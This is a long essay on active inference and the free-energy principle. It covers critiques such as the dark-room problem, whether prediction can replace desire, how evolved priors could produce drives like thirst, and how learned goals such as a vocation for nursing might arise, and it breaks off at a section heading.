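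Klein leaves the free-energy principle itself one defence, that it is an idealisation. Physicists learn from frictionless planes although none exist, and the principle might be useful in the same way while being, in Klein's words, "literally false to the world". Sims is fairly untroubled by this, since philosophers have said similar things about the laws of physics. But it is a large concession for a theory of human wants, because Klein allows that real organisms may have many kinds of motivational state, all consistent with the ideal. Anyone who wants to know why a particular woman took up nursing would then have to study those states.

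### The exchange of 2020

Sun and Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, brought the argument to a wider audience in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They accept that Friston's reply gets the agent out of the room, but they are bothered by how easily it does so. They compare it with an episode from the history of behaviourism. B. F. Skinner held that people do what they have been rewarded for doing. Noam Chomsky asked about activities that nobody rewards, such as talking to oneself or imitating the noise of a car. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves, because they find these things rewarding. Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then no longer explained anything.

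Sun and Firestone think that self-prediction may be in the same position. On this account, people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger in them, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Either people don't make such predictions, in which case the account is false, or one can posit a prediction to match any behaviour.

In one of two replies, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that these predictions are far from arbitrary, because an agent has to be optimistic to act successfully. It keeps foraging throughout a famine because its body still expects adequate glucose. Optimism also operates more flexibly at higher levels, as when a patient's confidence in a placebo reduces pain through changes as far down as the spinal cord. But optimism has to stay within limits, because someone who expects too much is soon disappointed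 and loses confidence in later expectations.

On this view, there is no essential difference between a desire and a belief. A prediction behaves like a goal while its precision is high and the agent thinks she can make it come true, and like a belief once she revises it to fit the evidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child who thinks she is very good at maths and then discovers that she isn't. When she revises her expectation, it becomes less like a goal and more like a belief.

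A child who stops expecting to be good at maths may still want to be good at it. Many such children do, and some want it more than before. If the goal and the expectation were a single state, she could not lose the expectation and keep the goal, so the example supports the view that goals are predictions less than it seems to.

They are more convincing when they answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that ordinary psychology can be circular too. It can say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable, which is no more informative. An explanation has to account for where the goal came from, and they believe that Bayesian learning can do this. They also say how their view could be tested. Once a researcher has specified an organism's body, its niche and its initial expectations, "everything else must follow" from the attempt to reduce long-term prediction error.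 This bold claim is more useful than the tautology of 2012.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent that minimises surprise would be curious. To avoid surprise over the long run, it has to know its surroundings, so it will accept some surprise now in order to learn. This is the epistemic value described in the previous section. They cite testable models of eye movements and of learning. Asked whether the approach will explain rollercoasters and poetry, they answer: "In the details, perhaps not." They don't count that as a failure, because they regard the principle as a framework for producing hypotheses.

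### The Homeostatic Room and the pessimist

In their reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone equip the room with a thermostat, an intravenous drip containing the right balance of electrolytes, and whatever else the body requires. This "Homeostatic Room" satisfies every bodily expectation, but they doubt that anyone would stay.

Curiosity might still get someone out of the room, at least for a while. Suppose the drip is portable, so that staying and going out carry the same risk and ambiguity. The occupant knows the room as well as the forager in the previous section knew a patch it had tried a hundred times, so another hour there offers 0.005 nats of novelty. A first walk outside offers 0.19. By the usual rule for choosing plans, she goes out about 55 per cent of the time. After a hundred walks, another walk also offers 0.005 nats, and she has no more reason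 to go out than to stay.

A real street has more to learn about than a berry patch, so her interest would fade more slowly than this. But Sun and Firestone point out that people replay a favourite song and reread a poem they know by heart, when their interest should have faded completely. They also mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip she has always wanted, though she will have little time to use what she learns. Seth and colleagues also don't specify whether the long run is a day or a lifetime, which makes it hard to say what their account rules out.

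Optimism could explain these cases if people were optimistic about songs, friends and hikes as well as glucose, but the best point in Sun and Firestone's rejoinder is that being optimistic means predicting that what one wants will happen. An ascetic who expects a day of solitary meditation and a guest who expects a feast are both optimists only because they want what they expect. If the theory is meant to replace desire with prediction, it cannot use desire to determine which predictions a person has. They add that defining optimism by what evolution favours won't help, since the ascetic's optimism conflicts with her evolved drives.

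A defender could define "optimistic" predictions as those that are precise and hard to revise, without referring to wanting. This avoids the circularity, but it no longer explains why the ascetic's precise prediction is of meditation and the guest's is of food.

Pessimistic predictions raise a separate difficulty. Someone on her way to a party predicts, from long experience, that she will drink too much, so she leaves most of her money at home and asks her friends to watch how much she drinks. If predictions make people act so as to fulfil them, hers ought to make her drink more, and her friends, who now expect it too, ought to fill her glass. Proponents can answer that only precise predictions about the body's own movements drive action, and that hers is not one of these. Van de Cruys and colleagues do give movement predictions this role. But then something has to determine which outcomes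 the movement predictions bring about, and the obvious candidate is what she wants.

### Does active inference abolish desire?

Sun and Firestone are defending what philosophers call the Humean view, after David Hume. On this view, a belief represents how things are, a desire disposes a person to change them, and neither produces action alone. Someone goes to the kitchen for water only if they want water and believe they can find it there. If the world doesn't match a belief, the person has a reason to revise the belief, whereas if it doesn't match a desire, they have a reason to change the world.

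The Humean view covers more than urges. Junker and colleagues use "desire" broadly to mean any attitude in favour of something, including admiration and the judgement that an act is one's duty. A nurse who stays late because she thinks she ought to is acting on a desire in this sense, even if she longs to go home.

Clark defended the opposite view in 2020. He treats a desire as a prediction of what one would observe if one acted in a certain way. On his account, wanting a glass of water is predicting that one is drinking it, and the prediction error lasts until one does. The prediction is partly like a belief, because it concerns what would follow from the action, and partly like a desire, because it causes the action.

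Junker and colleagues argue that both sides have overlooked a change in the theory. In the older version, which they call optimistic predictive processing, the agent has only predictions, some of which are favourable and hard to revise. Klein's objections and the problem of pessimism apply fully to this version. In the newer version, which dates from about 2015, agents choose plans by expected free energy and so have a separate distribution of preferred outcomes. The standard models keep beliefs about how the world works in two tables of probabilities, A and B, and preferences in a third, C.

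To show that this makes a difference, Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. The agent explores, finds only blue and correctly comes to expect blue everywhere, but it still prefers red. Because it can revise what it expects without changing what it prefers, they conclude that it has beliefs and desires in the Humean sense.

The same separation solves the party problem. Suppose the woman's preferences give probability 0.9 to a moderate evening and 0.1 to a drunken one. She predicts that she will get drunk with probability 0.8 if she takes a full wallet and 0.3 if she takes only a little cash. The first plan has a risk of 1.36 nats and the second 0.15, so she leaves most of her money at home. She can now use her prediction that she would get drunk to avoid doing so, because she compares it with a separate record of what she wants.

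An unfed agent that prefers to be fed leaves the dark room because staying carries a high risk. An agent fed by a portable drip leaves, if at all, for the novelty. An observer who saw only that an agent had left could not tell which motive it had, but feeding the agents would keep the first in the room and would not change what the second does. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the related mathematical point that an agent without preferences reaches the minimum of free energy when its beliefs about the world are accurate, whereas an agent with preferences also needs the world to match those preferences.

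The newer theory moves desire to a different place in the model without abolishing it. The contents of table C work as desires because they set the standard by which the agent ranks its plans and, in most models, don't change when the agent learns more about the world. Many proponents would resist the word "desire". Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook by Parr and colleagues, which describes expected free energy as replacing the notion of value with that of prior belief. But in this literature a "belief" is any probability distribution over states, whatever the agent does with it, so the contents of table C can be called beliefs and still work as desires.

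Admitting this makes the proponents' theory somewhat less simple. Junker and colleagues argue that the theory can either make do with a single kind of mental state or explain the whole of human action, but not both. They raise the same problem about how preferences change. If an agent updates its preferences by the same rule as its beliefs, it will come to prefer whatever it meets most often. If it uses another rule, that rule will explain much of what it values.

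### Desire as a prediction with priority

*Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) also explains desire through prediction, but doesn't accept this choice. It starts from the idea that some predictions, which it calls "first priors", take priority over others. It also gives feeling a role that earlier work had neglected. On this account, a person's feelings affect how reliable she takes the expected results of an action to be, and so how much precision the prediction of those results receives. Her priorities therefore change with her circumstances and feelings, and she experiences the world as full of invitations. When she is hungry she notices the bakery, and when she is lonely she notices the open door of the pub.

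This is a more lifelike picture of wanting than a table of probabilities, and it fits the way desires come and go. It also bears on a worry Junker and colleagues have about precision. If a person can raise the precision of a prediction whenever it suits her, the theory assumes, without explaining, someone who already wants things and sets the precision accordingly. Feelings are a better candidate for setting precision, since people don't choose them at will.

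Innate needs explain the direction of hunger and loneliness, because a body short of glucose or an infant without its mother is in trouble whatever it has learned. People learn to go to the bakery or the pub, but as a means of meeting those needs. The case is different for a nurse who hears a patient call out and feels drawn to go to him. Her feeling may well raise the precision of the prediction that she will go, but a visitor in the same corridor hears the same call and feels only embarrassment. Explaining that difference requires knowing how the nurse came to care.

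### Drives, and what they leave over

Friston's reply to the dark-room problem is basically sound for drives. An expectation of being fed or hydrated belongs to the body, so it can persist despite the evidence of a long famine. It comes from natural selection, which is outside the theory of surprise. Thornton's charge of triviality is also weaker here, because a physiologist can measure the range within which an animal keeps its blood glucose and then predict when it will look for food, without first watching it eat. The hunger striker is an exception, but she overrides the drive, which doesn't show that it was absent.

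The Homeostatic Room is weaker evidence against the theory than Sun and Firestone suggest. Their room meets the body's needs but provides no company. If attachment is an innate drive, a person could leave to find company, much as a thirsty person would leave to find water. A proponent can reasonably add this drive to the theory if there is independent evidence for it, such as the distress of infants left alone.

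Suppose the room has good company and a new puzzle every morning. The nurse of the first section might still want to go back to her ward, while her sister would be content to stay. Since the two have much the same innate makeup, the difference has to come from their experiences. Writing that difference into their C tables would record it without explaining it.

Van de Cruys and colleagues make a claim that can be better tested, that everything follows once the starting expectations are in place. A researcher would give both sisters the same starting expectations, add what each had lived through, and derive one's vocation and the other's indifference before looking at what they chose. Nobody in the 2020 exchange attempted this for any learned goal. Van de Cruys and colleagues list repetition and the example of parents and peers among the things that can make a prediction precise. That is a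 reasonable place to start, but the sisters had the same parents, so their parents' example does not by itself explain why they differed.

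## How are evolved priors supposed to produce innate drives?

Van de Cruys and colleagues claimed that everything an organism does must follow from its attempts to reduce prediction error, given its starting expectations. Proponents think natural selection built the expectations behind drives into each species, and they call these expectations evolved priors. They use these priors to explain why an animal that has never been short of water will search for it the first time it runs short.

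### From viable bounds to a drink of water

A land mammal can live only if the concentration of dissolved substances in its blood stays within a narrow range. Ancestors that stayed within this range passed on sensors that measure the concentration and circuits that respond when it moves away from a particular value. In the theory's terms, these circuits embody a prior centred on that value. The prior is very precise because even small departures are dangerous.

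Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 290 milliosmoles per kilogram, which is close to the human figure, with a standard deviation of 2. The surprise of a reading grows with the square of its distance from the centre. A reading of 292 carries 0.5 nats more surprise than one of 290, and a reading of 296 carries 4.5 nats more. The gap between the reading and the centre is the prediction error. *Conscious experience and emotion* (2026) describes Seth and Friston's version, in which predictions descending from the brain serve as a set-point for the body, and the error drives the nerves that control the internal organs.

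The kidneys can reduce the error for a while by retaining water, but they cannot add water that the body doesn't have. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), the neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst Mark Solms argues that drives originate at this limit, when the animal has to act on its surroundings. Detectors, mostly in the brain's hypothalamus, then trigger foraging, which Solms regards as an inherited prediction that whatever the animal needs is somewhere out in the world. At first the animal searches without knowing what it is looking for. Once it has found water a few times, it wants water in particular and knows where to go. Drinking brings the reading from 296 down to 292, the surprise falls by 4 nats, and the search ends.

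Calling the set-point a prior creates a difficulty, though, because an animal that firmly believed its blood was at the set-point would hardly notice that it was dehydrated. Separating preferences from beliefs solves this, and Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) also draw that distinction in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*. The evolved prior behind thirst belongs in the preference distribution, where evidence of dehydration cannot change it.

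### Feelings as error signals

Solms gives feeling a central role in this process. In his *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (2021), each bodily need has its own error signal, and an animal feels a growing error as unpleasant and a shrinking one as pleasant. Feeling is useful when reflexes and habits fail. Someone in a smoke-filled building has no ready-made prediction about which way to turn, but her sense of suffocation grows or fades as she moves, and she can use that to choose her direction. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, compare her with animals that lack feeling, which would move more or less at random. Only the lucky ones would survive to pass on whatever had inclined them the right way, whereas an animal with feelings can find the way out within its own lifetime.

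Solms extends the scheme to emotions, drawing on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who mapped emotional circuits in the brains of mammals. In *The Neurobiological Underpinnings of Psychoanalytic Theory and Therapy* (2018), Solms lists seven emotional needs:

- to explore and forage, which people feel as interest or curiosity
- to find sexual partners
- to escape danger
- to attack whatever frustrates them
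- to stay close to caregivers, with panic at separation and despair at loss
- to care for others, especially offspring
- to play

These needs come with innate predictions, by which Solms means stereotyped plans of action. A frightened animal freezes or flees, and an infant separated from its mother cries and searches for her. If the mother comes back, the panic fades, much as thirst fades with drinking. But the plans are very general, so an animal that has evolved to run away must still learn what to run from. The plans also conflict, as when a child is furious with the mother he depends on. Solms thinks children spend much of early childhood learning compromises between these plans.

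There is evidence for the seven emotional systems besides the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Without it, a sceptic might worry that a theorist could add an eighth need whenever some behaviour didn't fit the first seven. Solms reports that the emotional circuits have their own chemical messengers and receptors, and that electrical stimulation of the brainstem makes patients feel intense emotions for as long as the stimulation lasts. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still groom, play, defend themselves and mate, and the females raise pups, although less well than other mothers. This is good evidence that such drives need little of the detailed knowledge of the world that mammals store in the cortex. Solms concedes that researchers disagree about the number of systems. The psychologist Paul Ekman, for example, counts disgust as a basic emotion, while Panksepp classed it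 with sensory reactions such as pain.

It is more doubtful that the rats feel anything. Closer To Truth's *Solms's Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness* reports the objection that Solms assumes, but does not show, that emotional behaviour without a cortex comes with experience. The account of drives doesn't need that assumption, because a signal that steers a rat towards water explains its drinking whether or not the rat feels thirsty. Solms accepts that an unconscious mechanism could conceivably have done the same job as feeling.

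### Competing needs

An animal that is thirsty, tired and frightened cannot drink, sleep and flee at once. Solms thinks the choice takes place mainly in the periaqueductal grey, a small region of the midbrain where the error signals from all the needs converge. The neighbouring superior colliculi hold a rough map of what the surroundings offer. Following the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, Solms proposes that these regions rank the needs, taking into account the opportunities for meeting them. The animal feels the need that comes first and deliberates about it, while fixed routines handle the others. For example, a lecturer may notice her full bladder only when the lecture ends, and someone running for his life may wet himself without thinking about it.

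Solms and colleagues argue that an animal cannot simply add its needs together. If overheating and suffocation each scored eight out of ten, the "total need" would be sixteen out of twenty, and the animal could reduce it by cooling down while it suffocated. Yet the animal has to choose one course of action, and they accept that a single number, expected free energy, must ultimately determine the choice. They say this number comes from a model that keeps the needs separate.

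Two needs can share a common scale even if a large deficit in one adds more surprise than moderate deficits in both. Suppose one plan would leave an animal with a thirst of 2 out of 10 and an oxygen shortage of 8, and another would leave both at 5.5. If the animal added the deficits and chose the lower total, it would choose the first plan, with 10 against 11, and nearly suffocate. Under a bell-shaped prior, surprise grows with the square of each deficit, so the totals are proportional to 68 and 60.5, and the animal chooses the second plan. A common scale is therefore less of a problem than Solms suggests.

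Grimbly and colleagues, including Solms, have simulated this kind of competition. Their agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with one food tile and one water tile. It gets hungrier and thirstier at every step. Drinking reduces its thirst by a third of the full range, but the agent is under water while it drinks, where it loses oxygen twice as fast as it regains it on land. It dies if any of the three needs crosses its limit.

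The researchers compared two ways an agent could respond to an urgent need. It could receive more reliable signals about that need, which would make signals about its other needs less reliable, or it could strengthen its preference for the food or water that would relieve the need.

| Response to an urgent need | Average share of a 120-step episode survived |
|---|---|
| None | 56 per cent |
| Stronger preference | 67 per cent |
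| More reliable signals | 83 per cent |
| Both | 94 per cent |

These figures come from only eleven layouts of the grid, and the gain from stronger preferences alone could be due to chance. On 72 further layouts, both methods improved survival on average, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. But the researchers had expected changing preferences to help on the difficult layouts, and they found no clear benefit there. The comparison is also slightly biased against changing preferences, because oxygen has no tile of its own that an agent could learn to want, whereas the agent can receive better signals about oxygen directly.

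Two animals could therefore put thirst first for different reasons, one because it senses its thirst more clearly and the other because it wants water more. The simulation has the three needs and their lethal limits built in. It helps to explain how an animal could rank its drives, but biology has to explain where those drives come from.

### Priors at several timescales

*The hierarchically mechanistic mind* (Badcock, Friston and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of that origin from within the theory. It uses the term "adaptive priors" for inherited expectations that guide an organism towards unsurprising states, such as "I will keep moving until I am rewarded". On this account, selection specifies which states are valuable but not the details of how to reach them. Some of these expectations are part of the body's form rather than anything like a thought, as when having eyes amounts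 to expecting a world with light in it.

Badcock and colleagues distinguish four timescales on which such expectations develop: the evolution of the species, inheritance from one generation to the next, the growth of an individual, and the moment-to-moment activity of the brain. Genes specify only some adaptive priors. These tend to be typical of the whole species, and related animals may share them. Examples include hormonal systems, the circuits for reward and mood, personality traits, an infant's attention to faces, a fear of snakes, and the timing of puberty. Other adaptive priors come from experience or culture. Among these, Badcock and colleagues include language, the ability to infer other people's mental states, and practices that a community passes on through its surroundings, such as building shelters or following paths worn by earlier walkers.

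Badcock and colleagues say that only research can show how much of a given prior is genetic, and they expect genetic and learned priors to be closely entwined. For example, an infant who looks at faces is well placed to learn from the people it sees. In 2019 there was still little evidence that organisms start from inherited expectations and adjust them to local conditions. It came mainly from simulations, with some preliminary findings from animals, largely the water flea *Daphnia*.

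This broad definition is reasonable for a theory of development, but it makes "adaptive prior" a poor label for drives, because the term then covers both thirst and the habit of taking a worn path across a field. The evolved priors that matter for drives are only those that natural selection has favoured.

### Is natural selection Bayesian model selection?

Badcock and colleagues also say that natural selection is nature's way of performing Bayesian model selection. In this method, statisticians compare models by their evidence, which is the probability that each model gave the data in advance. *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* (2016) treats a genotype as a model and the organism that grows from it as an experiment that tests the model. The evidence for a genotype is then the probability that an organism with that genotype will be in an adaptive state.

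The mathematical basis of this claim is sound. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020) notes that, under "some mild assumptions", the replicator equation, which describes how the shares of different types in a population change, has the form of a Bayesian filter. *Metacognition as a Consequence of Competing Evolutionary Time Scales* (2022) traces the idea back to a theorem of the statistician R. A. Fisher, on which fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. In the simplest case, the two rules are

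new share of a type = old share × its fitness / average fitness

new probability of a model = old probability × its evidence / average evidence

If a type makes up 10 per cent of a population and each member leaves three offspring for every two left by each rival, its share rises to 14.3 per cent in one generation. A statistician who gives a hypothesis a 10 per cent probability, then sees data one and a half times as likely under it as under the alternative, would also raise that probability to 14.3 per cent by Bayes' rule.

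But the first rule has fitness where the second has evidence. For selection to favour organisms that avoid surprise, the fittest organisms must also be the ones most likely to stay in their characteristic states. However, fitness is reproductive success, and behaviour that kills an animal can increase it. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate frantically for a few weeks and then die as stress hormones wreck their immune systems. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies because her barbed sting tears out of her body. She rarely has offspring, but she protects the relatives who do.

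Suppose one kind of male has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year and fathers one surviving offspring on average, while another has a 10 per cent chance and fathers four. Offspring take after their fathers, and the two kinds start out equally common. If the evidence for each kind is its probability of staying alive, Bayesian model selection raises the first kind's share to 90 per cent. But counting both survivors and offspring, each male of the first kind leaves 1.9 animals on average and each male of the second leaves 4.1, so the first kind's share of the population actually falls to 32 per cent.

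Defenders can reply that the lineage, rather than the individual organism, has to persist. *A Variational Synthesis of Evolutionary and Developmental Dynamics* (2023) takes roughly this approach. It applies to any system in which events during a lifetime affect fitness and fitness affects later generations, and it expresses fitness in terms of free energy. An antechinus that mates and dies can then count as a good model of its niche. This reply keeps the link between fitness and free energy but gives up the simple argument from survival. An organism's need to persist directly explains its thirst, but not lust or the care of offspring, because an animal can keep its temperature and blood chemistry stable all its life without mating. When Solms says that the values of all living things make it good to survive "and reproduce", he adds a value that the argument from persistence doesn't account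 for.

Another mismatch, less important here, is that the fitness of a type often depends on how common it is, while the probability of data under a hypothesis doesn't depend on how many people believe the hypothesis. When males are scarce, parents who have sons leave more grandchildren, and they lose this advantage as males become common. The match with Bayes' rule still holds within each generation, but the "evidence" for having sons changes with the sex ratio.

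So a theorist who wants to know which priors evolution has built into a species has to find out what helped its ancestors to reproduce. Free-energy minimisation can describe the result, but it cannot replace that research. (People who die for strangers or for a cause are a harder case than the honeybee, and a later section discusses them.)

### What a genome can specify

Suppose selection favoured infants who stayed near their mothers. Their genomes would have to produce this behaviour, but there is no brain at conception, and an infant forms its concept of its mother only after meeting her. That concept is a pattern of connections that differs from one brain to the next. Nothing in the genome identifies the pattern, so no gene can attach a preference to it directly. The same is true of water, shelter and anything else an animal learns to recognise. In active inference terms, evolution cannot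 specify the preference distribution for states that the model doesn't yet contain.

The usual reply is that the genome fixes signals from the body, and the animal learns how they relate to the world. Long before brains evolved, organisms had chemical circuits that kept their internal conditions within bounds, and brains later received the output of these circuits as sensations. A genome could thus set a prior favouring low values of a hunger signal without encoding any concept of food. The young animal learns a model in which certain smells and tastes come before a fall in the signal, and it begins to look for them. In the same way, warmth, milk and the calming chemistry of being held could connect the attachment signal to one person. Solms notes that this bond takes about six months to form.

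In *What Predictive Brains Inherit*, a recent preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, the Montevideo neuroscientist Leonel Gómez-Sena argues that the free-energy principle describes a system that already has a generative model and explains little about where the model came from. He calls priors and values "sediment" that evolution has laid down in layers. A bacterium swims for longer in one direction if the concentration of a useful chemical is rising, and it needs no map or concept of food to do this. Later layers use what earlier ones can already do without rebuilding it, as a nervous system relies on cells that can already manage their own metabolism. On this account, a prior is a competence that an organism inherits from a slower process.

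Gómez-Sena adds that each layer makes mistakes less harmful. When evolution tries a variant that fails, animals die or, more often, leave fewer descendants. An animal that learns by trial and error may be injured or miss a meal, and one that can imagine the outcome loses only a moment. This gives a plausible reason for evolution to leave the details to learning, but it is a broad reconstruction and doesn't derive any particular drive. It is useful here mainly because it treats the content of priors as something to be explained by history, which fits the problem that the antechinus poses for the argument from persistence.

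Drugs are some of the best evidence that drives are tied to signals. Solms says heroin makes an addict feel that a caregiver is present when none is, because opioids in the brain carry the attachment signal. If the genome had specified the caregiver herself, the drug should not meet the need. Solms calls the result an illusion, since the addict still has no one to look after him, but the drive can respond only to the signal.

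Genomes can also specify some simple patterns in the outside world. Solms allows that parts of the brainstem contain crude images, and a detector for two dark patches above a third would be enough to turn a newborn towards most faces. Such detectors are easy to fool. A reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has outgrown her, because a gaping mouth in her nest triggers feeding. Her evolved prior concerns the mouth, so it leads her to feed her own young only if no cuckoo has laid an egg in the nest.

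Some of the genetic priors that Badcock and colleagues list are harder to explain in this way. One is shared intentionality, the human capacity to pursue a goal jointly with others, which has no obvious bodily signal or simple visual pattern. It may develop from simpler tendencies, such as following another person's gaze, but someone would have to show how.

Evolved priors therefore explain drives best where biologists can identify the signal. They account for the direction of thirst, its persistence when no water is available, and its presence in animals that have learned almost nothing. Badcock and colleagues' list includes personality traits, which implies that evolved priors can also differ in strength between people. The nurse may have been born with a stronger urge to care for others than her sister, and this could have attracted her to many kinds of work, including teaching, farming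 and raising a family. It could not have attracted her to nursing in particular, because hospitals are too recent for natural selection to have given her an innate concept of a ward or a patient.

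## How could a person acquire new goals during life?

Natural selection may have given the nurse a strong urge to care for others, but she acquired the goal of nursing during her life. Active inference researchers have proposed three ways this could happen. She could learn that nursing meets needs she already has. She could come to prefer nursing simply because she does it often. Or she could start nursing out of curiosity and continue for the same reason.

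### Regulating the body ahead of need

Animals often respond to a need before it arises, whereas a thermostat switches on the heating only after a room gets cold. Ivan Pavlov showed more than a century ago that digestive glands release enzymes before an animal starts to eat. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer named this kind of regulation "allostasis", or stability through change, because the body stays alive by changing its own settings in advance.

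Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, describe two ways of modelling allostasis in active inference. In one, by Klaas Stephan and colleagues, reflexes at the lowest level hold quantities such as blood pressure near an expected value, and a middle level sets that value and its precision. When an animal sees a predator, the middle level raises the expected blood pressure, and the reflexes raise the actual pressure to match, although nothing was wrong with the body beforehand. A top level monitors how well this regulation is working. Stephan and colleagues speculate that when regulation repeatedly fails, people lose confidence in their ability to cope, and that this contributes to depression.

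Pezzulo, Francesco Rigoli and Friston extended the idea from reflexes to planned behaviour in 2015. In their layered model, the higher levels represent longer stretches of time and guide the lower ones. To plan, an agent has to learn how its bodily signals change with its own movements and with events outside. A person might learn that she gets irritable without her morning coffee, or dehydrated if she exercises in the heat without drinking. Learning patterns like these lets her act before a need arises, for example by buying food before she is hungry. In a 2018 version of the theory, one hierarchy breaks goals down into steps, while another estimates what the person currently needs and uses that estimate to set the precision of each goal.

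Corcoran and colleagues apply this to a hungry person who can cook or order fast food. Fast food would end her hunger sooner, so cooking seems to go against the principle. They explain her decision to cook by her beliefs about its longer-term benefits, which might be to her health, finances or social life. Like the runner's bottle of water, the home-cooked meal is a learned means to other ends, at least some of them innate.

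A nurse could value her work because it satisfies innate drives. Her wages buy food, her colleagues keep her company, and her patients satisfy her urge to care for someone. On this account, her preference distribution has not changed since birth, and she has only learned that nursing leads to outcomes she already preferred.

### How the state of the body changes learned wanting

If learned goals serve drives, a change in the body should immediately change what an animal wants, without any new learning. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this with rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. A metal lever slid into the cage shortly before the researchers squirted an extremely salty solution into the rats' mouths. The rats hated the taste and soon learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of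 sodium, a condition these rats had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over to it, climbed on it and gnawed it, although they had not yet tasted salt again and had always found the solution disgusting.

Past results cannot explain why the lever attracted the rats, because all of those results were bad. The rats seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with the current state of their bodies. The hierarchical models can describe this easily. The rat has a fixed preference for a certain level of sodium and a learned belief that salt follows the lever. When its sodium falls, that belief makes the lever attractive.

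However, the rats also had to "know" that something salty would help. They had no experience to learn this from, so evolution must have supplied the link between the taste and the need. Hospitals have no innate link to any bodily need, so a person has to learn from experience that nursing provides what they lack.

The salt experiment supports the idea that learned wanting depends on bodily needs, but it doesn't favour active inference in particular. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the same idea and do without free energy. Most theories of reinforcement learning take rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin define the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it brings the body closer to its set-points:

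reward = D(before) − D(after)

D is the drive, which grows with the distance between the body's state and its set-points. If D is the square of that distance, the dehydrated animal in the previous section, whose blood is at 296 with a set-point of 290, has a drive of 36. A drink that lowers the reading by 4 reduces D from 36 to 4, so the reward is 32. If the animal's blood is already at 290, the same drink takes it to 286 and raises D from 0 to 16, so the reward is −16.

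With the bell-shaped prior from the previous section, the first drink lowers surprise by 4 nats and the second raises it by 2. These are the same two numbers divided by eight, with the sign reversed. For one need and one drink, both theories therefore rank outcomes the same way and in the same proportion. They differ on information, because active inference adds epistemic value and Keramati and Gutkin's theory has no equivalent. Their theory can also explain allostasis. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if later rewards and later deviations from the set-points are discounted in the same way, an agent that maximises its total reward also minimises its body's total deviation. In one of their simulations, an animal learns to warm itself up when a cue signals a coming injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature.

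An agent of either kind would pass the salt test if it predicted what would follow the lever and worked out the lever's value from the current state of its body, but not if it looked up a low value stored during training. The experiment is therefore evidence against stored values, but it doesn't show whether the animal's calculation involves free energy.

### Motives that outlive their needs

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that adult motives often become independent of the needs they once served. He called this "functional autonomy". One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker.

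If the banker had wanted the sea only as a means of earning a living, his longing should have faded once he learned that he could eat without it. Old associations can take a while to unlearn, which might explain a few months of longing, but it doesn't explain well why the longing would last for decades in someone who knows where his money comes from.

Proponents can answer that the sea must meet some other need, perhaps for exploration or for the company of a crew. This may well be true of many old sailors. But if proponents propose a new need whenever an old one no longer explains the behaviour, their account becomes trivial, as critics of the dark-room reply worried. To avoid this, they have to say which need the sea meets and predict what would happen if the person could meet it in another way.

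Suppose that teaching would give the nurse as much money, company and opportunity to care for others as nursing does. A model in which she wants nursing only for these things gives the two jobs the same risk, and if there is nothing more to learn in either, it predicts that she would choose each about half the time. The runner who buys water before a long run is indifferent in this way about which shop it comes from. But the nurse would see the offer of a teaching job as a request to give something up, even if she agreed that it would meet all her needs.

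Attachment makes this argument less decisive. An infant who has bonded with his mother will not accept an equally warm stranger in her place, although the bond grew out of an innate need. An innate drive can therefore produce a goal for which the person accepts no substitute, and the nurse may be attached to her work in a similar way. But the hierarchical models explain learned goals as steps in a plan, which gives a person no reason to refuse an equally good step. Something else must explain how a step comes to be valued for its own sake. Within active inference, the obvious candidate is a change in the preference distribution itself.

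### Preferring whatever happens most often

An agent can change its preferences by keeping a count of the outcomes it experiences. It gives each outcome a starting count, adds to the count whenever that outcome occurs, and then sets

preference for an outcome = its count / the total of all counts

Suppose an agent starts with counts of 1 and 1 for two foods, so its preference for each is 0.5. It then happens to eat the first food eight times. The counts become 9 and 1, and its preference for the first food rises to 0.9, however the food tastes. If the agent is certain to get the food it chooses, the first has a risk of 0.11 nats and the second 2.30. Under the usual rule for choosing plans, it takes the first food nine times out of ten.

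Each meal adds another count, so early luck is hard to undo. If the agent goes on choosing in this way, there is only 1 chance in 512 that it will end up eating the second food more often than the first in the long run. Yet an agent that has only just started, with counts of 1 and 1, is equally likely to settle on any mixture of the two. (Mathematicians know this process as Pólya's urn.)

This lets proponents explain something evolved priors could not, which is how two sisters with the same innate preferences can come to value different things because one spent a summer helping in a hospital and the other spent it in a shop. It also actually derives a learned preference from a starting point and a history, which the optimists in the 2020 exchange had said was possible.

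Preferences change more slowly when the starting counts are larger. If the agent had begun with counts of 100 and 100, eight meals would have moved its preference only from 0.5 to 0.52. A modeller can therefore keep an evolved preference stable by giving it very large starting counts, and let preferences about food or work change more easily by giving them small ones.

Da Costa and colleagues describe an agent that counts only to learn where its fixed reward is. If it misjudges which state it is in, it adds to the wrong count and learns the wrong thing. An agent that learns its preferences by counting comes to prefer whatever happens to it most often. It cannot be wrong in this way about what is worth having, because no fact about the outcome could show that it ought to have preferred something else.

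### Agents that learn to like holes and walls

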